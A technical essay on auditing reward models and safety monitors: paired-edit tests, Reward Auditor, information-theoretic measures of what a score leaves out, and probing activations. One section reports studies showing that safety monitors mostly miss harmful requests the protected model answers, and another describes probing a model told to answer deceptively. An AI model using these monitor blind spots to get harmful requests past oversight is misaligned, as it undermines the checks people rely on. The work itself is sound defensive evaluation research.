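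The calculation assumes that the 300 edits are independent draws from the cases of interest. Edits made by filling ten answer templates with thirty drug names each aren't independent, because a filter that ignores the dose in one version of a template may ignore it in all thirty.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a dangerous dose raises a filter's score by 1 point in calm answers and lowers it by 1 point in alarming ones, a pattern similar to the xor filter's flags. With 200 pairs of each kind, the average difference is zero, the standard deviation is 1, and the 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.08. This filter passes the equivalence test at a margin of 0.2, even though every edit moved its score by five times the margin.

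Cancellation on this scale occurs in practice. Singh compared two methods of compressing the same language model on 1,000 school maths problems and found that their average accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points. But 9.12% of answers were right only with one method, and 8.54% were right only with the other. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons. In a larger collection of published results, Singh found 145 cases in which a model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, and in 128 of them the two got different questions right.

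*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model on responses that a language model had written for prompts mentioning a person's race or gender. It scored each response with the original prompt, then again with only that attribute changed. Apart from any overall preference for one group, responses scored about 0.09 points higher when the prompt mentioned the race they were written for, and 0.15 points higher when it mentioned the gender they were written for. Comparing the two prompt versions' average scores over all the responses would cancel these bonuses, since half the responses were written for each version.

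The direction of the edit can matter too. Reber and colleagues found that making helpful responses unhelpful can have a substantially different effect from making unhelpful ones helpful. An auditor who only changes safe doses to dangerous ones won't know the effect of correcting a dangerous dose.

To catch such effects, the auditor should report separately the shares of pairs that rise and fall by more than the margin. By the same rule of three, if none of 300 differences exceeds the margin in either direction, fewer than about 1% of such edits are likely to do so, which is much closer to showing invariance than a small average is. The auditor can also choose subgroups in advance, such as children and adults, but each needs its own 215 pairs.

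### Reward Auditor

The most developed statistical test of this kind for reward models is Reward Auditor. Zang and colleagues call a reward model suitable under a given change to its inputs if the change doesn't lower its average confidence in the preferred response by more than a margin m:

average confidence before ≤ average confidence after + m

Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability, which can fall a long way without any loss of accuracy.

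The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether chance could explain the average, the method randomly reverses the signs of the drops and recalculates the test statistic many times. This works because, if the change had no systematic effect, a drop of 0.1 would have been as likely as a rise of 0.1. If c of the B rounds of sign-flipping give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

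A paired t-test would be simpler, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and Zang and colleagues found clear departures from normality in nearly every reward model they tested. Sign-flipping assumes instead that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the change had no effect.

A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size is above the margin. This margin is in standard deviations, while the one in the definition of suitability is in units of confidence, so an auditor has to be clear about which one they mean.

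Testing many changes at once produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a reward model with no faults would fail at least one about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported faults that are false alarms. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor runs L tests, finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no greater than 0.05 × k / L, and reports the k changes with the smallest p-values as faults. Their version also divides each threshold by an estimate of the probability that the change has no effect. This makes the test more sensitive in groups of changes where real faults seem common.

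They applied ten changes to examples from the chat section of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, and tested 26 reward models. Counting the significant drops in their results gives:

| Change | Applied to | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Meaningless username | Prompt | 12 |
| Meaningless web link | Prompt | 13 |
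| Typos | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Response | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Response | 9 |
| Synonyms | Response | 20 |
| Translation | Response | 22 |
| Translation with added detail and formatting | Response | 11 |

Zang and colleagues state that 21 of the 26 models fail on both kinds of change. Their detailed results show significant drops on both kinds for only 15 models and on at least one kind for 22, but faults are common by either count. The models were much more robust on maths and code than on chat and safety.

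Some drops are reasonable, though. If a user asks a question in English, two answers in another language may both be nearly useless, so a reward model could justifiably become less confident about which is better. The drops caused by usernames and web links are harder to justify.

The result also depends on the test examples, so a reward model that passes on one set may fail on another. The same method found far more faults on the safety section of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, than on RM-Bench's safety examples.

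### Does failing the audit matter for training?

Zang and colleagues chose five reward models rated low-risk in the audit and five rated high-risk. They used each one to train two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on clean prompts and the other on altered prompts, with instructions that steered its responses towards the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts, instructed to judge only logic, accuracy and depth.

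The higher a reward model's risk in the audit, the worse the copy trained under altered conditions generally did against its clean counterpart (rank correlation −0.881, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). The correlation for the change in the reward model's accuracy, the more traditional measure, was only −0.261 and not statistically significant.

This is encouraging evidence that confidence matters even when the ranking doesn't change. But the experiment used only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to make a correlation look stronger. The training prompts also came from the same benchmark as the audit examples. The experiment didn't test blindness to doses, since none of the ten changes was supposed to alter which response was better.

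### Reversing the hypothesis

Reward Auditor's null hypothesis is that the change has no effect, so a reward model that ignored doses would pass a test that edits doses.

Passing the test isn't evidence of invariance. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant drops in confidence, yet all ten of its effect sizes were positive, and the largest was 0.192. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't flag increases in confidence. With Markdown formatting, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had an effect size of −0.489, meaning that its confidence rose. This was a larger change than most of the significant drops.

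An auditor can keep the paired design and choose the hypothesis to fit the claim:

| Claim | What the data must reject |
|---|---|
| The score responds to dangerous doses | An average rise of m or less |
| The score is blind to dangerous doses | An average change of m or more, in either direction |
| The score reacts to dialect | An average change between −m and m |
| The score ignores dialect | An average change of m or more, in either direction |

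A finding of equivalence reveals a fault if the feature is dose but supports a clean result if it is dialect. As before, the test concerns only the average, so the auditor still has to look at individual pairs. A model can also fall between the margin for blindness and the response it should show. If a dangerous dose should raise the score by at least 1 point and the margin for blindness is 0.2, a model whose score rises by 0.5 is not blind to dose, but its response is still too small.

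For a feature on the must-change list, the safest default is to require evidence for the claim in the table's top row, so that a small sample counts against the filter. If the auditor instead assumes the filter works until a test proves it blind, the filter's developers can pass the audit by supplying very few examples.

For a reward model, the dose test can use one prompt with two responses that are identical except that one contains a lethal dose. The model should score the safe response much higher. If the safe response's average lead in score is reliably between −0.2 and 0.2, the model typically assigns it a probability of about 45% to 55% of being the better response, so the lethal dose has little effect on the model's preference.

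### Removing or swapping the prompt

Some answers are safe for one patient and dangerous for another. The auditor tests whether the score reflects this by editing the prompt and leaving the response unchanged.

There is good reason to suspect that reward models neglect prompts. A typical pair of responses appears in the training data with only one prompt, so a reward model can often learn to pick the winner from the responses alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in two of its training data sets with random ones. The gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

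Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran a more detailed test on maths problems. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. They repeated the selection after removing the question and after swapping it for another one. Some of the reward models score a solution step by step ("process") and others score it as a whole ("outcome"). The figures are average accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent:

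| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Real question | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize how little accuracy falls without the question, for example from 66.5% to 66.1%. But selection had added only 2.1 points in that case, so even losing the whole gain would have lowered accuracy only slightly. The Llama outcome model adds 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so it keeps about 70% of its benefit, which is still a lot for a model that isn't given the problem it is grading.

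The reward models may still use the question when they have it. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and shows what the problem was, so removing the question may take away little information. When Xu and colleagues instead changed the numbers in the question, the Skywork model's scores moved more than when they removed the question, evidently because the solution no longer matched the problem.

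Swapping the question makes practically every solution wrong, so even a perfect reward model would have no basis for choosing between them. A good reward model should therefore fall to roughly the accuracy of no selection, as the Llama models did. The smaller Skywork model looks suspicious because, even with the wrong question, it still picked solutions that were right for the original one slightly more often than no selection would.

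Removing the prompt shows how well the score works without it, while swapping in another prompt shows whether the score responds to a mismatch. For a safety audit, a small change to the prompt that reverses the correct verdict is more informative than either. For example, if the answer recommends 500 mg, the auditor can change "my husband" to "my two-year-old" in the question. The harm score should then rise, even though the response is the same.

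*Poolwise* (2026) describes controls that help interpret such tests. It scores each response under random prompts, the most similar prompts in the data, prompts of about the same length, related tasks and three paraphrases of the original prompt. Comparing random prompts with similar ones can expose a reward model that gives lower scores under any obviously unrelated prompt but doesn't distinguish an adult from a toddler. The paraphrases show how much scores move when only the wording changes. *Poolwise* records both the average shift and the average size of the shift regardless of direction, so opposite effects can't cancel unnoticed.

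### Splitting a score into two parts

Mao and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much of a reward model's preference comes from the responses alone. They split the gap between the scores of two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is whatever remains:

gap = prompt-related gap + prompt-free gap

The gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses under the same prompt. To find the prompt-free part of it, the method scores the same two responses under many prompts and solves for the number g that makes the average of σ(gap − g) equal ½. Subtracting g removes the reward model's average preference for either response. Suppose the gaps under three equally likely prompts are 3, 1 and −1. Then g is 1, because σ(2), σ(0) and σ(−2) average exactly ½, and the prompt-related parts are 2, 0 and −2.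 This example weights the prompts equally, but the actual method gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses.

They checked the split on data built to encourage a bias towards length, in which the longer response was preferred in 80% of the pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap quickly grew in favour of longer responses. Prioritising pairs with a small prompt-free gap gave the reward model an average accuracy of 55.8% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 50.6% for ordinary training.

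Another data set used by Mao and colleagues is a good model for an audit. For half the pairs, they added a copy whose prompt also asked for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the previously rejected response the right one. A reward model that ignores prompts can't get both the original pair and its copy right. Ordinary training on this mixture gave 46.4% accuracy, compared with 52.0% without the reversed copies. Prioritizing pairs with a small prompt-free gap raised accuracy on the mixture to 51.6%.

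A large prompt-free part isn't always a fault, since instructions for making a nerve agent deserve a low score under almost any prompt. The split also assumes that the two parts add up to the score, which Mao and colleagues accept may not hold for every reward model. The split is more useful for finding suspicious pairs than for deciding whether a model is blind to the prompt.

### When the edit changes too much

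A paired test is less reliable when the two texts differ in more than the target feature. Language models are convenient for rewriting text, but they often make unwanted changes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they told it to change only the target feature.

The researchers measured the damage with a feature that shouldn't affect a film review's score: whether it starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with the other kind of letter. One review with typos scored −7.6, while its rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The more typos they added, the larger this false effect became.

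The solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turns the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, and the auditor compares the two rewrites with each other. Neither has typos, and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate stayed close to zero no matter how many typos the originals had. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

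A rewriter's unintended changes can also hide a real effect. If a dangerous dose lowers a reward model's score by 1 point and the rewriter's tidier prose raises it by 1 point, the two effects cancel, and a single rewrite makes the reward model look blind to doses.

Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. The first assumption would fail if the rewriter lengthened responses to make them more helpful and shortened them to make them less helpful, because the comparison would then still include a difference in length. Reber and colleagues add that there is no objective measure of whether a rewrite is good enough, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites.

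These are the main failures to look for:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The edit doesn't change harm | The pharmacist gives both versions the same label | Discard the pair before scoring |
| The edit also changes length or tone | The two versions differ in average length, or readers notice a different tone | Edit by program, or match the versions on length and tone |
| The rewriter has a style of its own | Changing the feature back doesn't restore the original score | Compare two rewrites |
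| The edited text is unnatural | Readers can tell which version is the edited one | Rewrite the surrounding text, or add a control edit |

Unnatural text is the hardest of these to avoid when editing doses. If a program changes 500 mg to 5,000 mg but leaves a later reference to "one 500 mg tablet", the harm score may rise because the answer contradicts itself. To check for this, the auditor can make a control copy in which 500 mg becomes 400 mg, which is still safe but contradicts the later sentence just as plainly. If both edits raise the score by 1 point, the filter has reacted to the contradiction and may not respond to the dose at all.

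Removing large parts of an input can also make the results hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues found that the reward model's scores changed more when they removed every step of a solution, leaving only the final answer, than when they removed the question or half of the steps. The reward model may rely on the reasoning, or it may have rarely seen a bare answer in training, which would make its score for one unreliable.

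## Measuring the safety information that the score leaves out

A controlled edit can show that a filter does not respond to the dose, but not how much that matters. How much it matters depends on how often the dose decides whether an answer is harmful, and on how much of the danger the score already reflects in other ways, such as through tone. The missing information, I(S; X | T), measures the combined effect.

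The filter computes T from X, so someone who has both knows no more about S than someone who has X alone. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(S; X) = I(S; T) + I(S; X | T), and therefore

I(S; X | T) = I(S; X) − I(S; T)

In the dose-and-tone example, the text holds 0.811 bits about harm and the tone filter's flag holds 0.311, so the flag leaves out 0.5 bits. Calculating this required exact probabilities, which nobody has for real answers. But an auditor can estimate the difference by training one model to predict harm from the score and another to predict it from the score and the text, then comparing their errors.

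### A drop in prediction error

The right measure of error is log loss. A model that gives harm a probability of p pays −log₂ p if the answer is harmful and −log₂(1 − p) if it isn't. A 50% forecast always costs 1 bit, while a 90% forecast costs 0.15 bits when the answer is harmful and 3.32 bits when it isn't. The lowest average log loss that anyone could reach from the score alone is H(S | T), the uncertainty about S that remains once the score is known. With the full text it is H(S | X). The missing information is the gap between them:

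I(S; X | T) = H(S | T) − H(S | X)

To estimate it:

1. Collect answers that the filter was not trained on, label them for harm, and set some aside as a test set. Edited versions of the same answer must all go on the same side of the split.
2. Recalibrate the score. On the answers outside the test set, fit a curve that turns each score into a probability of harm.
3. On the same answers, train a challenger, a second model that predicts harm from the score together with the dose, or together with the whole text.
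4. Compare the two average log losses on the test set.

An auditor can estimate I(S; V | T), the second condition in the definition of a blind spot, by giving a challenger only the score and the dose. Giving the challenger the whole text instead provides an estimate of all the safety information missing from the score, whichever feature it belongs to.

For the tone filter, recalibration gives alarming answers a probability of 1 and calm ones 0.5, and the average log loss is 0.5 bits. A challenger that is also given the dose makes no mistakes, so the loss drops by 0.5 bits, as expected. With 400 test answers, the differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 95% interval for the drop is about 0.45 to 0.55 bits.

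A real challenger is never perfect, which makes the estimate too low. Bad recalibration makes it too high.

### Why the score has to be recalibrated first

Suppose the tone filter assigns a 99% chance of harm to alarming answers and 1% to calm ones. Half the calm answers are harmful, and each of those has a log loss of 6.64 bits, so the average log loss across all answers is 1.67 bits. An auditor who skipped recalibration would report 1.67 bits of missing information, although the text contains only 0.811 bits about harm.

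*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates the sources of error:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss comes from attaching the wrong probabilities to the scores. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to texts with different risks. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that remains even with the full text. For the overconfident tone filter, the three losses are 1.17, 0.5 and 0 bits. Under log loss, the grouping loss equals the missing information, and it is zero only if the score is sufficient. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) worked out the connection between sufficiency and such decompositions for probabilistic forecasts in general.

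Calibration loss and grouping loss need different repairs. A new calibration curve removes calibration loss but can't separate texts that already share a score. For grouping loss, *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) repeats earlier advice to train a new model.

Two more filters show how misleading the raw figures can be. Half of the texts have a 90% risk of harm and half have a 10% risk. One filter, an example from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, always outputs 0.5. The other separates the two groups perfectly, but its outputs of 0.999 and 0.001 are too extreme.

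| Bits | Always 0.5 | Exaggerating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the raw output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log loss after recalibration | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Lowest possible log loss from the text | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Missing information | 0.53 | 0 |

Without recalibration, a sufficient score appears to leave out as much safety information as a constant score. Recalibration is even more important for reward models than for classifiers because reward model scores aren't probabilities.

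The curve must also be flexible enough. If harm is common at low and high scores but rare in between, a curve that can only rise will miss the pattern, and the auditor will count information that the score contains as missing. (An operator with a single threshold can't use that information either, so it may be worth reporting both figures.)

An easier check does not require a challenger. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) compares error rates between subgroups of answers in which language models have the same confidence. The spread in error rates gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. For a harm filter, the auditor could take all answers that score about 0.5 and compare those that contain dangerous doses with the rest.

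### Information that somebody can use

Mutual information includes information in the text that no available model could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The mutual information between the messages and the enemy's plans is high because an analyst with unlimited computing power could break the code, even though an analyst with limited computing power and no key would learn nothing about the plans.

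Their alternative is usable information, which depends on a chosen family of models, F. (They write the family as 𝒱, but V is already the feature here.) Let f(S | X) be the probability that a model f gives to the true label after reading X. Then:

H_F(S | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(S | X) over all models f in F

I_F(X → S) = H_F(S) − H_F(S | X)

H_F(S) is the same quantity for models that get no input. If F contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. F must allow a model to ignore its input, so that extra input never makes the best prediction worse. For common families, the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. A simple family makes the estimate more reliable but may fail to capture how the text relates to harm.

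Processing a text can add usable information, although it can never add mutual information. Decoding a message, for example, makes its contents available to models that couldn't decode it themselves. A score can therefore hold more usable information about harm than the text it came from. If a large reward model detects that a dose is lethal, a small challenger may predict harm better from that model's score than from the original answer. An auditor who gave this challenger only the text might then get a negative estimate of the information the score leaves out.

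The remedy is to give the challenger both. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the conditional form of usable information, which in this setting is

I_F(X → S | T) = H_F(S | T) − H_F(S | T, X)

Their reason for it applies to audits. The common method of subtracting a baseline's performance from a source's fails when the two contain different information. In the running example, the tone filter and the dose each hold 0.311 bits about harm, so subtracting gives zero, as if the dose added nothing. Together they hold 0.811 bits, so the dose adds 0.5 bits.

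### Testing data sets for sufficiency

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turn usable information into a set of pass-or-fail tests. Their subject is training data and not scores, but one of the tests is a sufficiency test in almost exactly the sense used here. For a feature of the text, such as its swear words, they estimate five quantities and compare each with a small tolerance, usually 0.01 bits. Each quantity gives two opposite tests, which makes ten:

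| Usable information about the label in | Passes if above the tolerance | Passes if below |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text | Viability | Unviability |
| The feature alone | Applicability | Inapplicability |
| The text without the feature | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity |
| The whole text, once the feature is known | Insufficiency | Sufficiency |
| The whole text, once everything except the feature is known | Necessity | Redundancy |

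Which test a data set should pass depends on its purpose. In a data set for detecting hate speech, swear words should help with detection (applicability) but shouldn't be enough on their own (insufficiency).

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a well-known collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The tweets held 0.649 bits of information that a small language model, DistilGPT2, could use. A list of offensive words held 0.563 bits, or 87% of the total. The insufficiency test passes at a tolerance of 0.01 bits and fails at 0.1. A classifier that did little more than look for those words would do well on this data set, and a benchmark built from these tweets would hardly penalize a classifier for missing hate expressed in polite language.

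They also examined preference data, which is used to train reward models. One data set, SHP, comes from Reddit, and its preferred response is the one with more upvotes. For T5-base, another small language model, the pairs held 0.117 bits of information about which response was preferred. The difference in length alone held 0.066 bits, more than half as much. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, length held 0.037 bits. Length was not sufficient in either data set, since the text added 0.069 bits in SHP and 0.079 in the Anthropic data. When the researchers removed SHP pairs in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, a language model trained on the rest wrote answers averaging 57 words instead of 109, with almost no loss of accuracy on held-out preferences.

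The tolerance of 0.01 bits looks too strict for estimates like these. If the figures for SHP were ordinary mutual information, the text would add 0.117 − 0.066 = 0.051 bits beyond length, but the direct estimate is 0.069. The gap of 0.018 bits may be estimation error, or it may be real, because a small model that is bad at counting words can make better use of a text once it is given the length. Either way, an auditor shouldn't conclude much from a result of 0.015 bits.

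The choice of family can also decide the result. In UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by GPT-4, the non-English parts held only 0.0003 of the 0.0247 usable bits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data set is effectively monolingual. But T5-base learned mainly from English, so a multilingual model might find more usable information in those parts.

To audit a score, the auditor runs the sufficiency test from *Data Checklist* with the score in place of the feature. The test then measures whether the text adds information beyond the score, which is the same as the challenger procedure. Later work has mostly changed the baseline and the source of the extra information. Two studies from autumn 2026 use a language model's refusals as the baseline, and others look for the extra information inside the reward model.

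### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

A safety classifier usually guards a language model that already refuses many harmful requests. If the classifier flags only what the model would refuse anyway, it can have excellent recall on a benchmark and prevent nothing. The useful quantity is I(S; M | R), the information that the classifier's flag (M) adds about harm (S) once we know whether the model refuses (R).

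Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, collected 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and wrote several versions of each with the same aim. The model under protection, Gemma-4-31B, responded eight times to every version, and a request counted as answered if at least one response complied. Seven monitors then judged the requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Four of them read only the text. The other three read the protected model's activations, including Latent Guard, which checks whether the activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. These are the results for the versions that the model answered most often, 340 of 647:

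| Monitor | Flagged, of requests refused | Flagged, of requests answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor did worse on the harmful requests that the model answered, which are the ones where a monitor is needed. The column for answered requests matters more than the ratio, because a monitor with a ratio of 2 could still catch half of these requests. Suppose that an operator looks only at requests the model answers, that half of them are harmful, and that the false-alarm rate is still 1%. A flag from gpt-oss-safeguard would then carry about 0.32 bits about harm, and one from Llama Guard 3 about 0.007 bits.

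Combining monitors helped little, because they tended to miss the same requests. The model refused 344 requests in their plainest version but answered them in another version. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, and all seven together missed 184 when their combined false-alarm rate was held to the same 1%. Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the monitors reacting to the same surface features of a request. The main results held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, but the work on causes used only one protected model, and all requests were single messages in English.

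Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treat refusal as a rival detector. They tested 15 open models with 38 "readers", simple classifiers that work from a model's activations, on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts that differed in style from the training data. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For a fair comparison, they set each reader's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The medians across models were:

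| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, reading at the end of the request | 32% |
| Text-only classifier trained on the same examples as the probe | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |

The median gain over refusals within a model was 7.4 points. This is smaller than the 12-point difference between the last row's median and the median for refusals, because a difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. Much of the gain seems to come from better measurement of the model's own reluctance. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that the study had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial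 or sanitized answers, or refusals that used different wording.

A further test supports this reading. When two models disagree about whether to refuse a prompt, a score that depends only on the prompt can't match both decisions. Mishra and colleagues built a statistic that is zero for such a score and positive if each model's score follows its own refusals. Every reader with a value of at least 0.25 beat the refusals by 4 to 10 points, while every reader with a value of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. No reader had a value in between. The readers that did better than refusals therefore tracked them, but also recovered the degrees of reluctance that a yes-or-no refusal discards, much as a score contains more information than its flag.

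The study tested only simple readers at two positions, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and each threshold rested on about 24 flagged harmless prompts. The comparison also has the weakness that Hewitt and colleagues found in subtracting a baseline. The linear probe ties with refusals, but it would still be valuable if it caught different prompts. The formula for the gain makes this visible. With r for the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses:

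gain = (1 − r) × share of answered prompts caught − r × share of refused prompts missed

For Latent Guard just before the reply, the median values give 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, a gain of roughly 12 points and a loss of 2. An operator who keeps the refusals alongside the monitor avoids that loss, though the false alarms from the two may add up. Neither study measures the added information directly by comparing a predictor fitted on refusals alone with one fitted on refusals plus the monitor.

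The two studies' results for Llama Guard 3 also seem to conflict. In the first study, it caught almost none of the prompts that the model answered, while in the second it did better than refusals. The studies used different prompts, and the first allowed 1% false alarms while the second allowed about 4.5%. Anyone who claims that a monitor adds little should report the false-alarm rate and the model that the monitor protects.

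### Directions that the final layer ignores

If the challenger finds information missing from the score, the developers will want to know where the model lost it. The model may never have computed that the dose was dangerous, or it may have computed this and then discarded the result in the last step.

In the most common design, that last step is simple. The reward model turns the text into a list of numbers h, the final activations, and computes a weighted sum of them:

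T = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and only movement along that direction changes the score. Suppose there are two activations with weights 3 and 4, and b is zero. Making the dose dangerous changes the activations as follows:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Score, 3h₁ + 4h₂ | Probe, 4h₁ − 3h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Dangerous dose | 5 | −2 | 7 | 26 |

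The score stays at 7 even though both activations change a lot, because the change (4, −3) is at right angles to the weights (3, 4) and so adds 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0 to the score. A probe with weights 4 and −3 can tell the two doses apart perfectly.

A real model's score can leave out far more information. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines the Skywork reward model, whose 4,096 final activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Most of the information in those directions, such as the topic of the text, is presumably harmless to ignore.

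The geometry is exact only for the activations that enter the last layer. Many models rescale the activations just before that layer. A change in an ignored direction before the rescaling can still move the score, because it can lengthen the activation vector, and the rescaling then shrinks the component that determines the score. Earlier in the network, later layers can turn an ignored direction into one that affects the score. Some reward models also have no single set of weights. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examines, has 19 objectives and weighs them differently for each prompt.

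There is some evidence that ignored directions hold useful information. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) split the activations of image models into the part a final linear layer used and the part it ignored. On every dataset except ImageNet, the ignored part was better for classifying images than the layer's output.

Li, Fu and Guo (2026) show cases in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* where a reward model gives two opposite responses similar scores but has clearly different final activations for them. They used the activations to find similar responses to the same prompt and moved the scores of those responses closer together during training. This raised the trained model's win rate by up to 6.3 points on one benchmark and 8.3 on another. Linking responses by their scores instead gave little or no benefit, and shuffling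 the activations between responses made results worse. But using activations from the model being trained, instead of the reward model's, also gave a moderate improvement, so part of the gain may come from averaging out noise among similar responses rather than from preferences the score left out.

### Probing a reward model for what its score omits

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of six probing tasks for reward models, covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final activations to predict a label that people or earlier data sets had given the response. The easy version of each task has two labels and the hard version has three. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average scores, with 79.6% on the easy version and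 67.0% on the hard one. It scored 90.9% on easy harmlessness but only 51.5% on hard correctness, and no model ranked near the top on all six tasks.

Accuracy is a poor measure for these results. Probes on five reward models score exactly 90.9% on easy complexity, and probes on two score exactly 54.5% on easy harmlessness, as they would if they had found nothing and always chose the more common label. Usable information avoids this problem by subtracting what a model could predict without any input.

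Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. For every task, the probe's accuracy on the hard version had a correlation above 0.8 with the language model's win rate against the starting model. The reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so more data could have improved both probe accuracy and win rate without one causing the other.

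The main limitation of these probes for a blind-spot audit is that they don't account for the score. A probe that predicts harmlessness with 90.9% accuracy may be using information that the score already contains. Conditional probing fixes this by training one probe on the score alone and another on the score and the activations. The drop in log loss from the first to the second estimates how much safety information was available to the final layer but left out of the score.

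Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech the layers of ELMo, an early language model, add to its plain word representations. The usual method of subtracting a baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests that the information fades. Conditioning on the word representations instead gave 0.22 and 0.20. The drop between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the apparent fading concerned information that the words already supplied.

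An auditor can combine the probe with the full-text challenger to locate a loss:

| Text adds to the score | Activations add to the score | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, about as much | The final layer |
| Yes | Yes, but less | Partly the final layer, partly earlier |
| Yes | No | Before the final layer, or in a form the probe can't read |

If the final layer discards the safety information, retraining that layer alone may be enough. If the information is lost earlier, the developers probably need to retrain more of the model or start from a better one.

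### Decodable does not mean used

A filter's score may ignore the dose even if the developer can show an auditor a probe that reads doses from the filter's activations with 99% accuracy. This happened in the table of two activations above, where the probe was perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, lists further reasons to be cautious about probes. A probe may detect something correlated with the feature, such as tone instead of dose, and a powerful enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

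Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe reads from a model's activations with the information the model uses to answer. Their probe detects truth and falsehood in the activations of Gemma-2-9B on a task that instructs the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of simpler components, and ranked the components once by how closely they match the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components that were high in both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of components that were high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

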